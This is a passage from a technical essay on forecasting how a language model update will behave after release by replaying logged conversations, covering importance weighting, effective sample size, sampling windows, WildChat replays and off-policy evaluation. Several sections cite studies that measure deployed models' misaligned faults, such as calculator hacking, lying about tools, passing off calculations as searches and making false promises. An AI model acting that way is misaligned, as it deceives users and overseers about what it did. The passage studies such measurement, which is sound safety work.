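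Statisticians call a change in the mix of inputs covariate shift if the outcome for any given input stays the same. A developer can detect it by sorting each week's inputs into categories with the same classifier and comparing the share in each category. The developer must forecast the mix after release from the recent trend, the same month last year or what customers do with a trial version.

If a shop cuts its refund period from 30 days to 14, a reply that used to be right may now be wrong, even though the customer's message is the same. Weighting can't fix this, because the message is as common as before. The shop can still use its old conversations if it gives both models the new policy and has the grader apply it. Comparing old inputs with new ones won't reveal such a change, so the shop has to keep track of its own policies, prices and legal duties. It can also have people regrade some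 old replies under the current rules. If they reject replies that earlier graders accepted, the old labels are out of date.

New kinds of input are easiest to foresee when the release makes them possible. If an update lets the assistant read images, for example, the developer can expect users to send images, which the earlier log won't contain. Other new kinds of input arrive without warning, such as questions about a strike at a delivery company. A developer can look for these by counting the inputs that fit none of the existing categories.

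Changes in people's habits caused by the release itself are the hardest to detect beforehand, because no customer has used the candidate yet. Once an A/B test begins, the developer can compare the two groups' inputs over the same days. Holidays and news affect both groups alike, so any lasting difference between their inputs probably comes from the models.

### Weighting the log to match the expected mix

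Let *p*(*x*) be the frequency of an input *x* in the log, *q*(*x*) its expected frequency after release, and *f*(*x*) the chance that the model fails on it. The developer wants the failure rate after release, Σ *q*(*x*) *f*(*x*), but has inputs that occur with frequency *p*. Multiplying and dividing by *p*(*x*) gives

Σ *q*(*x*) *f*(*x*) = Σ *p*(*x*) × [*q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*)] × *f*(*x*).

The right side is an average over the log in which each input is weighted by *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*), called the importance weight. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) defines this weight the same way for training a model, where the weighted average loss on old data is an unbiased estimate of the loss on new data. The formula also matches the one for oversampling risky inputs, except that in oversampling the developer chose both probabilities, and here *q* is a forecast.

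Nobody can forecast how often each message will occur, so developers weight groups of messages. Suppose a company's assistant handles chat, coding and agent tasks, and the company expects agent tasks to grow from 5 to 20 percent of its traffic.

| | Chat | Coding | Agent tasks | Overall, log mix | Overall, expected mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the log | 70% | 25% | 5% | | |
| Expected share | 50% | 30% | 20% | | |
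| Weight | 0.71 | 1.2 | 4 | | |
| Incumbent's failure rate | 1.2% | 2% | 6% | 1.64% | 2.4% |
| Candidate's failure rate | 1% | 2% | 8% | 1.60% | 2.7% |

The candidate fails slightly less often than the incumbent on the log. On the expected mix, its failure rate is 0.5 × 1% + 0.3 × 2% + 0.2 × 8% = 2.7%, or 30 more failures per 10,000 inputs than the incumbent. Neither model's failure rate on any type of task has changed. The ranking reverses because the log contained few of the tasks on which the candidate is worse.

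Weighting also makes the estimate less precise, because a few inputs now count for a lot. The usual measure of the loss is the effective sample size,

*n*_eff = (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*²,

where *w* is the weight of each input in the sample. A sample of 10,000 from this log has about 7,000 chats, 2,500 coding requests and 500 agent tasks. The weights add up to 10,000 and their squares to about 15,170, so the weighted sample is worth about 6,590 equally weighted inputs.

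Even that figure is too optimistic here. It treats outcomes as equally variable in every group, but agent tasks fail more often than chats, so their outcomes vary more, and the log has only 500 of them. Working from the groups directly, with *q*ₛ for the expected share of a group, *r*ₛ for its failure rate and *n*ₛ for its sample, the variance of the candidate's weighted rate is

Σ *q*ₛ² *r*ₛ(1 − *r*ₛ) / *n*ₛ.

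This gives a standard error of 0.26 percentage points. A fresh sample drawn in the expected proportions would need only about 3,700 inputs to reach the same standard error.

The comparison of the two models also depends mostly on those 500 tasks. The candidate failed 40 of them and the incumbent failed 30. If both models failed on 20 of the same tasks, the 95 percent interval for the two-point gap runs from −0.1 to +4.1 points. The company has a reason to worry about agent tasks, but it hasn't yet shown that the candidate is worse at them.

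If the log holds more agent tasks than the sample does, the best solution is to replay more of them. To estimate the candidate's rate on the expected mix with 10,000 inputs, the company should take roughly a third from each group. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes another remedy for unstable weights, which is to raise them to a power between 0 and 1. A power of one half raises the effective sample size in the example to about 9,300, but the result then applies to a mix of 61 percent chat, 28 percent coding and 10 percent agent tasks instead of the expected mix. Statisticians developed this method for training models, where accepting some bias can be worthwhile, but in a release decision it mostly hides how little the developer knows about agent tasks.

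### Where weighting fails

Suppose the update lets users send images, and the company expects 10 percent of inputs to contain one. Their share of the log is zero, so the weight would be 0.1 divided by zero. A sum over the log contains no images to put a weight on, and it leaves that part of the traffic out. If the candidate fails on 2.7 percent of everything else, its overall rate is

0.9 × 2.7% + 0.1 × (failure rate on images),

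which could be anything from 2.4 to 12.4 percent. No choice of weights will narrow that range. The company needs other evidence, such as handwritten tests or a trial with volunteers.

A group that hardly appears in the log is almost as bad as one that is missing. If a sample of 10,000 inputs contained only ten images, each image would have a weight of 100, and the effective sample size would fall below 1,000. Even if the candidate handled all ten correctly, its true failure rate on images could still be as high as 26 percent.

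Weighting also fails when behaviour changes within a group. The calculation above assumes that the candidate will keep failing on 8 percent of agent tasks. Perhaps 80 percent of the agent tasks in the log are short, with a failure rate of 5 percent, and the rest are long, with a failure rate of 20 percent. If customers begin to trust the agent with longer work and half of the tasks become long, the failure rate for agent tasks rises to 12.5 percent. The overall rate will then be 3.6 percent instead of the forecast 2.7 percent, even though the company predicted the share of agent tasks correctly.

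This can happen in many ways in real usage. In a June report, Anthropic (2026) found that the median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds in Claude's chat and Cowork products, but a single human prompt in Claude Code, its coding agent. A group called "blog posts" would put both in the same row of the table. Results can also vary with the person asking. In its March report, Anthropic found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier succeeded about 3 percentage points more often than newer users on the same narrowly defined tasks. Claude itself judged the success, and people who get poor results may have stopped using it, so this doesn't prove that practice helps. But the cause hardly matters for a forecast, because an influx of new users could raise the failure rate on every task without changing the mix of tasks.

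The company could address this by dividing the inputs more finely, by task length or user experience, but the groups quickly become small. If it splits its agent tasks into short and long and expects each to make up 10 percent of traffic, the effective sample size drops from 6,590 to about 5,080, and only 100 of the 10,000 inputs are long agent tasks. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) reports that, in training, weighting may fail when the effective sample size is small, and that using fewer features can increase it.

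A feature of the inputs needs weighting only if its share will change and the comparison between the models depends on it. If the models compare the same way on long and short chats, the company can ignore chat length, however much it changes. The company also doesn't need to weight long agent tasks if their share will stay the same, even if the models compare differently on them.

### Users who adapt to the new model

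When people get a better model, they may write different prompts for it. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, measured how much this matters. They asked 1,893 people to reproduce a target image as closely as possible by writing at least ten prompts for an image generator. They randomly assigned participants to DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 rewriting each prompt out of the participant's view. For each prompt, they generated ten images and averaged the images' similarity to the target.

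People with DALL-E 3 got closer to the target than people with DALL-E 2. To find out why, the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 3, which is a replay in all but name. They could then split the gain into two parts:

total gain = (new model, old prompts − old model, old prompts) + (new model, new prompts − new model, old prompts).

A replay measures only the first bracket, which accounted for 51 percent of the gain. The other 49 percent came from people adapting their prompts to the better model. A developer who relied on the replay would have been right that DALL-E 3 was better, but would have expected only about half the improvement.

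The experiment offers little evidence that a language model could usefully update the old prompts before the replay, since GPT-4's rewriting eliminated 58 percent of DALL-E 3's advantage. But GPT-4 was rewriting prompts to improve them in general, without access to the target image, and the experiment took place in December 2023. A current model given examples of how people changed their prompts after earlier releases might do better.

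Adaptation can also make a good update look bad. Suppose that the growth in agent tasks in the example happens only if the company releases the candidate, because it comes with a new agent feature. Then the failure rate will rise by 1.06 points, from 1.64 percent under the incumbent to 2.7 percent under the candidate. The change in mix accounts for 0.76 points of this rise, since the incumbent would also have failed on 2.4 percent of the new mix. Only the remaining 0.3 points come from the candidate being worse at the same work. The company may be happy that customers attempt harder tasks, so it should report the two figures separately.

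### When nobody can predict the mix

A company often can't say whether agent tasks will be 10 or 30 percent of its traffic by next spring. It should then start by reporting the difference between the models for each group. In the example, the candidate's failure rate is 0.2 points lower on chat, the same on coding and 2 points higher on agent tasks. Any reader with a different forecast can work out the overall change:

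change in failure rate = −0.2 × (chat share) + 2 × (agent share).

Setting this to zero gives the mix at which the decision reverses. The candidate does worse whenever the share of agent tasks is more than a tenth of the share of chat. If coding stays at 25 percent, that happens once agent tasks reach 6.8 percent of the traffic, up from 5 percent in the log. A rough forecast is enough to see that this lead is fragile. It would also be enough to see that the lead was safe if the reversal required a 60 percent share of agent tasks.

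The reversal point is calculated from the estimated failure rates, so it is as uncertain as they are. At the upper end of the interval for agent tasks, the candidate is 4.1 points worse on those tasks, which already makes it worse overall on the log's mix of tasks. At the lower end, it is slightly better on agent tasks, and no mix reverses the decision.

*The s-value* (2021) presents a related, more formal calculation that measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how sensitive a statistical result is to changes in the distribution of the data. One version changes only the distribution of a chosen variable, such as the kind of task, and keeps the distribution of everything else given that variable fixed. This helps identify which kind of change threatens a result most. But the method considers only cases that already occur in the data, so a result can look stable and still fail on a new kind of input,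 such as images if none were recorded.

The company can also bound the loss without agreeing on a single forecast. Suppose its product managers agree that chat will be between 40 and 70 percent of traffic, coding between 20 and 35 percent, and agent tasks between 5 and 30 percent. Because the change in the failure rate is a weighted sum of the shares, its highest and lowest values lie at the extremes of those ranges. The best case for the candidate is 70 percent chat and 5 percent agent tasks, which gives 4 fewer failures per 10,000 inputs. The worst is 40 percent chat and 30 percent agent tasks, which gives 52 more. The possible loss is therefore much larger than the possible gain.

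### How much of OpenAI's error came from the inputs

A developer can use the error of a past forecast to estimate how large input shift tends to be, after separating input shift from environment error. Williams and colleagues used a self-replay to separate the two for GPT-5.4.

The full forecast was furthest off for calculator hacking, where it predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the live rate was 35.2, an error of a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect simulated environment, the largest error for any fault would have been a factor of about 2.5. Since errors from the environment and from input shift multiply, the environment must have contributed a factor of at least eight to the calculator hacking error. OpenAI treats this as good news because it expects the simulation to be easier to improve than the match between old and new inputs. If OpenAI is right,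 input shift will become the main source of error as the simulation improves.

The factor of 2.5 is not a general limit on input shift. The forecast used inputs from December 2025 and January 2026, and the check used inputs from March, only about two months later. GPT-5.4 was also an update within a series, and people used it in much the same way as its predecessor. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence about a model that suddenly gains new kinds of abilities.

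A faulty simulation can also hide input shift. If the simulated browser doesn't work properly, the model may rarely misuse it on either set of inputs, and the two rates will look alike even if real users have started asking for many more calculations. The estimate could instead be too high, because some counts were tiny. A forecast of 1.3 extremist replies per 100,000, in a sample of about 200,000, represents two or three cases, and chance alone could easily change that by a factor of two.

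### How far back to sample

Developers can reduce input shift by replaying more recent conversations, but this leaves fewer conversations to replay. Williams and colleagues chose long windows, such as December 11 to January 31 for GPT-5.2, to cover more situations and reduce seasonal effects. They later thought the most recent data might have been better.

They did this because the rates moved so much while a single model was in service. For each fault, they compared the week-to-week variation under one model with the change from that model to the next. For the median fault, the weekly variation was larger. Switching models made more difference than the passing of time only for the most changeable faults, those above the 75th percentile. Taken at face value, this means that a sample a few weeks old could throw off a developer's estimate of a fault's rate about as much as the update itself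 changes that rate.

The weekly variation may not come entirely from changes in the inputs. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that changes to the system prompt may have caused some of it, in which case newer inputs wouldn't help. A developer could check by replaying inputs from each week on one model with one system prompt, so that only the inputs differ. Some of the variation may also be due to chance. If the weekly rates for GPT-5.2 came from the roughly 200,000 conversations in the main sample, each week had about 27,000. Unsafe replies about self-harm occurred at a rate of 5 per 100,000, which would be one or two cases a week, and a count that small can double or drop to zero without any change in the inputs.

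Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, treat the choice of window as a trade-off. A longer window gives more data and less noise, but it includes older periods that may differ more from the present. Say that a shop can replay 10,000 inputs from each week, that one week's comparison of two models has a standard error of 0.18 points, and that the true difference between the models drifts by at most 0.02 points a week. With *k* weeks of data, the combined error is roughly

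0.02 × (*k* − 1) + 0.18/√*k*.

This is 0.18 for one week, 0.14 for three and 0.20 for eight, so three weeks is best. If the drift were 0.1 points a week, the shop should use only the latest week.

Nobody knows the drift in advance, so Han and colleagues estimate it from the data. Their method calculates the result for every window length and compares it with the results from all shorter windows. If two results differ by more than noise can explain, the method counts the excess as drift. It then picks the window with the smallest sum of drift and noise. They prove that this does as well, up to a logarithmic factor, as choosing the window with full knowledge of the drift.

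The method can also directly estimate the difference between two models' failure rates. This may allow a longer window than estimating either rate alone, because a week of unusually hard questions raises both rates and can leave the difference unchanged. But the estimate is for current inputs, so a company that expects its traffic to change after the release still needs weights.

Weekly and seasonal patterns make the newest data a less reliable guide to the inputs an update will receive. Anthropic found that personal use made up about 35 percent of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays and just under 50 percent at weekends, so a window should contain whole weeks. Around the US tax deadline, requests about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May, and they dropped sharply on April 16. A company planning an April release could replay conversations from the past few weeks,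 which reflect how people use the current product, and weight them by each topic's share of requests last April to account for the season.

For GPT-5.5, OpenAI replayed conversations broadly representative of recent GPT-5.4 traffic.

### WildChat as a test of severe input shift

WildChat provides a test of what happens when the inputs are years out of date. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WildChat*, offered people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to collect and publish their conversations. The service ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. According to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), the collection holds 1,039,785 transcripts from April 2023 to May 2024, and fewer than half are in English.

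Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the fault rates with those in live ChatGPT traffic. The mean error factor was 2.44, against 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. Both figures include environment error, so the gap between them is a better guide to the accuracy lost by using old public data than 2.44 alone. The loss is surprisingly small for inputs two or three years old that volunteers wrote for much weaker models.

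The test was less successful at ranking models. The WildChat replay correctly predicted which of two models would show more of a given fault 63.9 percent of the time, significantly better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. But a release decision usually depends on this kind of comparison, between two similar models, and the replay would get more than one in three wrong. WildChat is therefore more useful for estimating roughly how common a fault will be than for choosing between the current model and its update.

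*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion post to the OpenAI study, gives figures that look different.

| | Williams and colleagues | Sheahan and Carroll |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | The same three, GPT-5 and o3 |
| Faults | 20 | 19 |
| Mean error factor, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 | 2.44 | Roughly 3 |
| Misalignment faults, grader sees reasoning | 2.5 | 3.6 |
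| Misalignment faults, grader doesn't see reasoning | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| Ranking of models | 63.9% of pairs correct | Mean rank correlation 0.57 |

Most of the differences come from what each analysis included. Sheahan and Carroll explain that some of their numbers differ because they tested additional models. The lists of faults also differ slightly, since the post adds biological risks and leaves out awareness of being evaluated and a separate category for sexual content involving minors. The two measures of ranking are on different scales, and five models that span several generations are probably easier to rank than three closely related models.

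The post also states that the WildChat errors were only 1.86 times larger than those of a replay on private data, while the figures from Williams and colleagues give a ratio of 2.44 to 1.75, or about 1.4. The post compares the WildChat errors with those of a replay on the model's own traffic, which no developer has before release. The 1.75 figure comes from traffic to earlier models, so it already includes some input shift.

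Sheahan and Carroll pick out six faults that seem most connected to agent work, such as lying about tools, and report that their errors were about 37 times larger than those of the other faults. This is hard to reconcile with the average error factor of 3.6 that the same post gives for the eight misalignment faults, which include these six. An error factor can't be less than 1, so on an ordinary average the six would have a mean of at least 37, and the eight a mean of at least 28. The 37 must come from some other calculation, which the post doesn't define. Perhaps a few extreme ratios dominate it.

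Forecasts for the six faults were also significantly worse on a second measure in the post, which is based on likelihood. But this measure penalizes a forecast that is off by a given factor more heavily when the fault is common, and the six include the four most common faults in GPT-5.4's live traffic. So forecasts probably were worse for agent work, but neither figure shows by how much.

Forecasts there are likely to be worse because about two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3 percent consisted only of a greeting. Giving more weight to the longer and more technical conversations might improve the forecasts for ordinary chat, but it can't make up for a collection with almost no long tasks that involve many tool calls. Old inputs can still reveal new faults. For example, GPT-5.1 passed off calculations as searches about as often on WildChat as in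 real use.

More recent public data isn't always better. A newer version of WildChat runs to July 2025, but its daily conversation counts have huge spikes late in the period. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, therefore used only conversations from before September 2024.

Outside researchers, who have no private log to replay, can still use WildChat to compare models from different companies on the same inputs. Sheahan and Carroll did this with 15 models from four companies, using GPT-5.4 to check each model's replies to 10,000 prompts for any misaligned behaviour. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes conversations, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. This agreement is much higher than the 63.9 percent, but that figure compares WildChat with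 live traffic, one fault at a time, while this one compares it with another test, using a single overall score. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both tests may largely reflect general quality, such as how often a model makes things up or ignores instructions. If so, a company could learn little from the ranking about the one fault it cares about, even if the ranking is right overall.

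## When the model's answer changes what the user does next

Suppose the customer with the missing parcel first writes that it never came. The incumbent asks for the order number, and she replies, "It's 48213. Can I have a refund?" In the replay, the candidate instead finds the order through her account and says that the parcel is on a van and should arrive before noon tomorrow. If the developer then adds her recorded second message, she seems to respond to this news with an order number that the candidate didn't ask for. She might have written "Great, thanks", asked for a later delivery or closed the window. The developer can't tell which from the log, because the incumbent never told the customer about the van.

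This problem would remain even if the overall mix of use stayed the same after the release, because the same customer with the same parcel would still write a different second message if the model's first answer changed.

### Three ways to replay a conversation

The simplest solution is to regenerate one reply and stop, as Williams and colleagues do. This measures how the candidate would answer if it took over from the incumbent at a random point in a conversation. They call it a single-turn approximation because it may miss how a user and a model adapt to each other.

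Because the incumbent wrote the earlier replies, this design can make the two models look more alike than they will be in service. Suppose a model is more likely to make a false promise once it has already made one, because it reads its own earlier replies. In conversations with no false promise so far, the incumbent makes one in 1 percent of replies and the candidate in 2 percent. After a first false promise, both make another in 20 percent of replies. In live use, the incumbent's rate at the sixth reply is 1.9 percent and the candidate's is 3.7 percent, a difference of 1.8 percentage points. In the replay, the candidate reads the incumbent's first five replies, which contain fewer false promises than its own would, so its measured rate is only 2.9 percent and the difference is about one point. If the candidate were better than the incumbent, the replay would understate the improvement in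 the same way.

The incumbent's earlier replies, good and bad, also affect how the candidate performs in the replay. A candidate that never asks for the order number looks fine from the second message on, because the incumbent has already asked for it. A candidate that would have solved the problem in its first reply still has to answer five angry messages that the customer would not have sent it.

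A developer can instead regenerate every reply in the conversation, each time from the recorded history up to that point. This shows whether the candidate gets worse as conversations get longer, but it still measures each reply without the consequences of the candidate's earlier ones. If the candidate falsely promises a refund in its first reply, the history before its second reply contains the incumbent's honest answer, so the candidate never has to deal with a user who expects the refund. Adding up the scores for all the replies therefore overstates the quality of the conversation when a candidate's mistakes have lasting effects.

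Combining the candidate's own earlier replies with the user's recorded messages produces the exchange about the van, and a grader may blame the candidate for its confused answer to a confusing message. Putting the incumbent through the same procedure doesn't make the comparison fair, because the incumbent's new replies usually resemble its old ones and the recorded messages still fit them fairly well.

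Finally, the developer can have another language model play the customer. The simulator gets a description of the customer's situation, such as the order number and the wish for a refund, and answers the candidate's messages. Only this design can measure whether a whole conversation solved the problem and how many messages it took, but it does so for simulated customers. If they patiently answer every question, a candidate that asks six questions before it acts will do better than it would with real people, some of whom would leave after the second. The simulator may also give one of the models an advantage, for example if the two come from the same model family and write in the same style.

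### Estimating from real reactions

None of these designs uses a real person's reaction to something the candidate did, but off-policy evaluation does when it works. Rawat (2026) describes it in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* as learning about one decision rule from data that a different rule generated.

The simplest version is the matching method of Li and colleagues, which keeps only the log entries where the candidate rule would have made the recorded choice. Say a news site has 20 articles and a log of 100,000 visits in which it picked the article at random. The candidate rule's choice matches in about one visit in 20, so about 5,000 entries remain. If visitors clicked in 250 of them, the estimated click rate is 5.0 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 4.4 to 5.6. The site would need a log of two million visits to get as much information as 100,000 live visits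 would give.

The proof that this works assumes that visits are independent draws from the same population and that the site chose every article with equal probability. Under those conditions, the kept entries look just like visits the new rule had served itself. Li and colleagues tested this on about 40 million randomly served visits to Yahoo's front page in November 2009. They compared the estimates with results from another group of users, who saw whichever article had the highest estimated click rate at the time. The estimated and observed click rates were very close, for single articles and for each day overall.

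They also tested three rules that learned from clicks as the rules ran. The offline and live click rates didn't match exactly because Yahoo sometimes forced an article onto the page for business reasons, so the researchers checked whether the ratio between the two rates was the same for each rule. They plotted one rule's daily ratios against another's, where a slope of 1 would mean that both were equally distorted. The slope was 1.019 for two simple rules and 1.113 when one was a more complex personalised rule. They concluded that the method still ranks rules reliably, but an error of that size could hide a small improvement.

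The method is also worse for users, since most of them see a random article instead of a good one. Abensur, Lempel and colleagues (2019), in *Productization Challenges of Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits*, call the amount of random traffic it needs its main drawback. Their company, Outbrain, recommends content on other companies' websites. When the rule under test picks a different option from the one in the log entry, they draw a recorded response to that option from a similar visitor at about the same time. This assumes that responses stay stable over the chosen period. The substitution helps most with rules that learn as they go, which need a long run of feedback. It adds little for a fixed rule, because the responses come from the same matching entries that Li and colleagues would have kept.

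### Weighting the entries

A site that doesn't want to choose uniformly can still use its log, as long as it records the probability of each choice. Let *r* be the outcome of a visit (1 for a click and 0 otherwise), *a* the article the visitor saw, *π*(*x*) the article that the new rule would choose for visitor *x*, and *p*(*a*|*x*) the probability with which the site chose *a*. Inverse propensity weighting estimates the new rule's click rate as

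*V* = (1/*n*) Σ *r* × 1[*π*(*x*) = *a*] / *p*(*a*|*x*),

where the bracket is 1 if the choices match and 0 if they don't. A choice that the old rule made only one time in 100 counts 100 times, to stand in for the 99 visitors who would have seen that article under the new rule but saw another. The formula requires correct probabilities, and it requires that the old rule sometimes made every choice that the new rule would make.

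With 20 equally likely articles, every match has a weight of 20, and 250 clicks in 100,000 visits again give 5.0 percent. Unequal probabilities are riskier. Suppose the site shows its most popular article to 81 percent of visitors and each of the other 19 to 1 percent. The new rule would show the popular article to 80 percent of visitors and choose one of the others for the rest. About 65,000 entries match. Of these, 200 have a weight of 100 and the others a weight of 1.2, so the effective sample size is only about 4,800, slightly less than with uniform choices.

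*Evaluating stochastic seeding strategies in networks* (2018) notes that *effective sample size* is an old idea from survey research. It depends only on the weights, so a team can calculate it from the probabilities before running an experiment and change the probabilities if the result is too low. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) also uses it to widen confidence intervals, since the usual formula can make them too narrow when a few entries have most of the total weight.

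Plain weighting has an odd flaw. If 5,100 visits happen to match instead of 5,000, with 255 clicks, the estimated click rate is 5.1 percent. The estimated share of visitors who don't click is 4,845 × 20 / 100,000, or 96.9 percent, and the two shares add up to 102 percent. The self-normalised form fixes this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by *n*:

*V* = Σ *wr* / Σ *w*, where *w* = 1[*π*(*x*) = *a*] / *p*(*a*|*x*).

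This gives 5.0 percent, the same as the click rate among the matching entries. It introduces a small bias that disappears as the log grows, but usually reduces the variance.

The correction matters most when a team uses the log to choose among many candidate rules. A search for the highest plain estimate can pick a rule merely because its weights happen to add up to too much on this log. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015) call this "propensity overfitting" in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*. In their experiments on training classifiers, the self-normalised form consistently did better than the conventional one.

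### Combining weights with a model of the outcome

The site could also train a model to predict the chance of a click for any visitor and article, and average its predictions for the articles the new rule would choose. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, call this the direct method. Replaying a chatbot's inputs and grading its new replies is essentially the same method, with the grader in place of the click model. The method uses every recorded input, whether or not the new choice matches the recorded one, but any bias in the predictions carries over to the result.

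Their doubly robust estimator starts from the predictions and corrects them with the real outcomes where the choices match. If *q*(*x*, *a*) is the predicted outcome, then

*V* = (1/*n*) Σ { *q*(*x*, *π*(*x*)) + [*r* − *q*(*x*, *a*)] × 1[*π*(*x*) = *a*] / *p*(*a*|*x*) }.

Suppose the model predicts a click rate of 6 percent for the articles the new rule would choose. That means 306 clicks in the 5,100 matching visits, but there were only 255. The correction is −51 × 20 / 100,000, or −1.02 percentage points, which lowers the estimate to 4.98 percent. Prediction-powered inference corrects a grader in much the same way, with human labels in place of clicks.

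The doubly robust estimator is so named because its bias is zero if either the predictions or the recorded probabilities are exactly right. Let Δ be the error in the predicted outcome and δ = 1 − *p*/*p̂*, where *p̂* is the recorded probability and *p* the true one. The bias is the average of Δ for the direct method, the average of δ times the true outcome for weighting, and the average of Δ × δ for the doubly robust estimator. Suppose the site believes that it shows each article 5 percent of the time, but technical failures reduce this to 4.5 percent, so δ is 0.1. If the true click rate is 5 percent and the predictions are off by one percentage point, the direct method is off by one point, weighting by 0.5 points, and the doubly robust estimator by 0.1 points.

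Dudík and colleagues tested the three methods on nine public classification datasets. They knew every right answer, but for each example they revealed only whether one randomly chosen label was correct. Over 500 repetitions, the direct method had by far the largest bias. Weighting and the doubly robust estimator were both unbiased, and the doubly robust estimator had the smaller error.

The doubly robust estimator's advantage over plain weighting depends on the outcome being measured. In the click example, the variance formulas give standard errors of 0.31 points for the doubly robust estimator and 0.32 for plain weighting. Most of the noise comes from whether each visitor clicks, and a better prediction of the average doesn't remove it. If the outcome were whether a problem was solved, with a success rate of 80 percent and predictions off by five points, the standard error would fall from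 1.24 points to 0.57. Self-normalising removes much of the same noise without a model. *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation* (2026) argues that subtracting a baseline from the outcomes works better than rescaling the weights.

These formulas all concern a single choice. If a conversation involves three choices among 20 options each, a new rule matches all three logged choices only once in 8,000 conversations. A causal reading also requires the log to include everything that influenced both the choices and the outcome. Rawat's survey calls this condition sequential exchangeability. If staff sometimes took over a chat after an angry phone call that isn't in the log, the weighted result will be misleading.

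### Why weighting breaks down for long text

A language model makes a choice at every token, which is a word or part of a word. The weight for a logged reply is therefore a long product,

*w* = Π [candidate's probability of token *t* / incumbent's probability of token *t*],

where each probability depends on everything before that token. The average weight is 1, so *n* logged replies are worth roughly *n* divided by the average of *w*².

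Imagine that at every token the incumbent chooses between two words with equal probability, while the candidate chooses them with probabilities of 61 and 39 percent. The ratio is then either 1.22 or 0.78, and its square averages about 1.05. If the tokens are independent, the averages multiply, and for a reply of 200 tokens

1.05²⁰⁰ ≈ 17,000.

A log of one million replies would be worth about 58. For a reply of 20 tokens the factor would be only 2.7.

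A developer may not notice the problem from the log alone. In this example a typical reply has a weight of about 0.006, and the average reaches 1 only because a few replies have enormous weights. Unless the log is huge, those replies probably aren't in it. The logged weights may then look fairly even, and the effective sample size calculated from them will be much too high.

Real tokens aren't independent, and many are almost certain under both models, so the actual loss could be much smaller, though it could also be larger. If the squared ratio averages 1.01 per token, the factor is about 7, and if it averages 1.10, the factor is about 190 million. For models that reason before they answer, the developer would also have to include the hidden reasoning, which can add thousands of tokens.

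The same problem appears on a smaller scale in advertising, where choosing four products in order from a list of 20 allows 116,280 different banners. *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (2016) tested weighting on banners with one to six product slots. The variance grows roughly with the range of the inverse probabilities. For banners with four or more slots, the largest inverse probabilities were so high relative to the number of samples that ordinary confidence intervals are probably invalid.

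Neither self-normalising nor the doubly robust estimator solves this. With self-normalising, a handful of replies still determine the result. The doubly robust estimator works only if the grader is so accurate that the correction hardly matters, and then the correction mostly adds noise.

### Ways around the long product

*Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses clicks on generated sentences to choose better prompts. It avoids the product by counting the response to one sentence partly towards similar sentences, which greatly reduces the variance. This assumes that people react similarly to similar sentences. That may be reasonable for film descriptions, but a single "not" can reverse the meaning of a reply about a refund.

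Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, deal with the same product when training a model on replies from a slightly older version of it. They take its nth root, where n is the number of tokens in the reply. This keeps the weights close to 1 and makes training more stable, but the weighted average no longer estimates how the new model would perform. That is acceptable in training if the model still improves, but someone deciding whether to release the model needs the estimate.

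A support team could also weight replies by what they do, ignoring their wording. Suppose each of the incumbent's replies either asks for information, offers a refund, offers a replacement or refuses. If the incumbent sometimes does each of these in similar situations, the team can estimate how customers would react if the candidate offered replacements more often. This assumes that the reaction depends only on the type of reply. The estimate would miss the effect of a candidate making the same offers in an irritating tone, and updates often differ in this way.

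A replay can also continue for as long as the recorded messages still make sense. After each new reply, a grader judges whether the customer could plausibly have sent her next recorded message in response, and the replay stops if not. This is a loose form of matching, and it ends most replays early. If 60 percent of messages still fit at each step, only about 8 percent of conversations last for five steps. Those conversations are also unrepresentative, because they are the ones in which the candidate behaved like the incumbent.

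### Evidence that recorded histories mislead

An older test of question answering shows that fixed conversation histories can change which model appears best. The standard method gave a system a series of questions about a passage, replacing its earlier answers with correct ones before each new question. In *Ditch the Gold Standard*, Huihan Li, Gao and colleagues (2022) instead had people talk with the systems and judge the answers. These conversations differed greatly from the recorded ones, and the two methods ranked the systems differently. Rewriting the recorded questions to fit a system's own earlier answers brought the automatic scores closer to people's judgements. Those systems were far weaker than current language models, which may cope better with a slightly odd history.

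A developer can test a driving model on a recording by comparing its steering with the human driver's at each moment, or let it drive in a simulator. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, found that two models with the same error on recordings could differ dramatically when they drove. In a recording, the next frame shows the car where the human driver steered it, whatever the model does. In a simulator, a small steering error moves the car towards the kerb, where the model needs skills that a recording of good driving hardly tests. The researchers also found that choosing better recordings and error measures made tests on recordings considerably more useful.

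Even the Yahoo log had a mild version of this problem. Under the live rule, people who returned to the page kept seeing the same winning article, and someone who has ignored an article several times is less likely to click on it. Visitors in the random log mostly saw a different article each time, so they didn't tire of any one article. Li and colleagues knew what the effect was, so they were able to remove the discrepancy by counting a user's consecutive views of the same article as a single visit. In a conversation, earlier replies can influence later messages in too many ways for such a simple correction.

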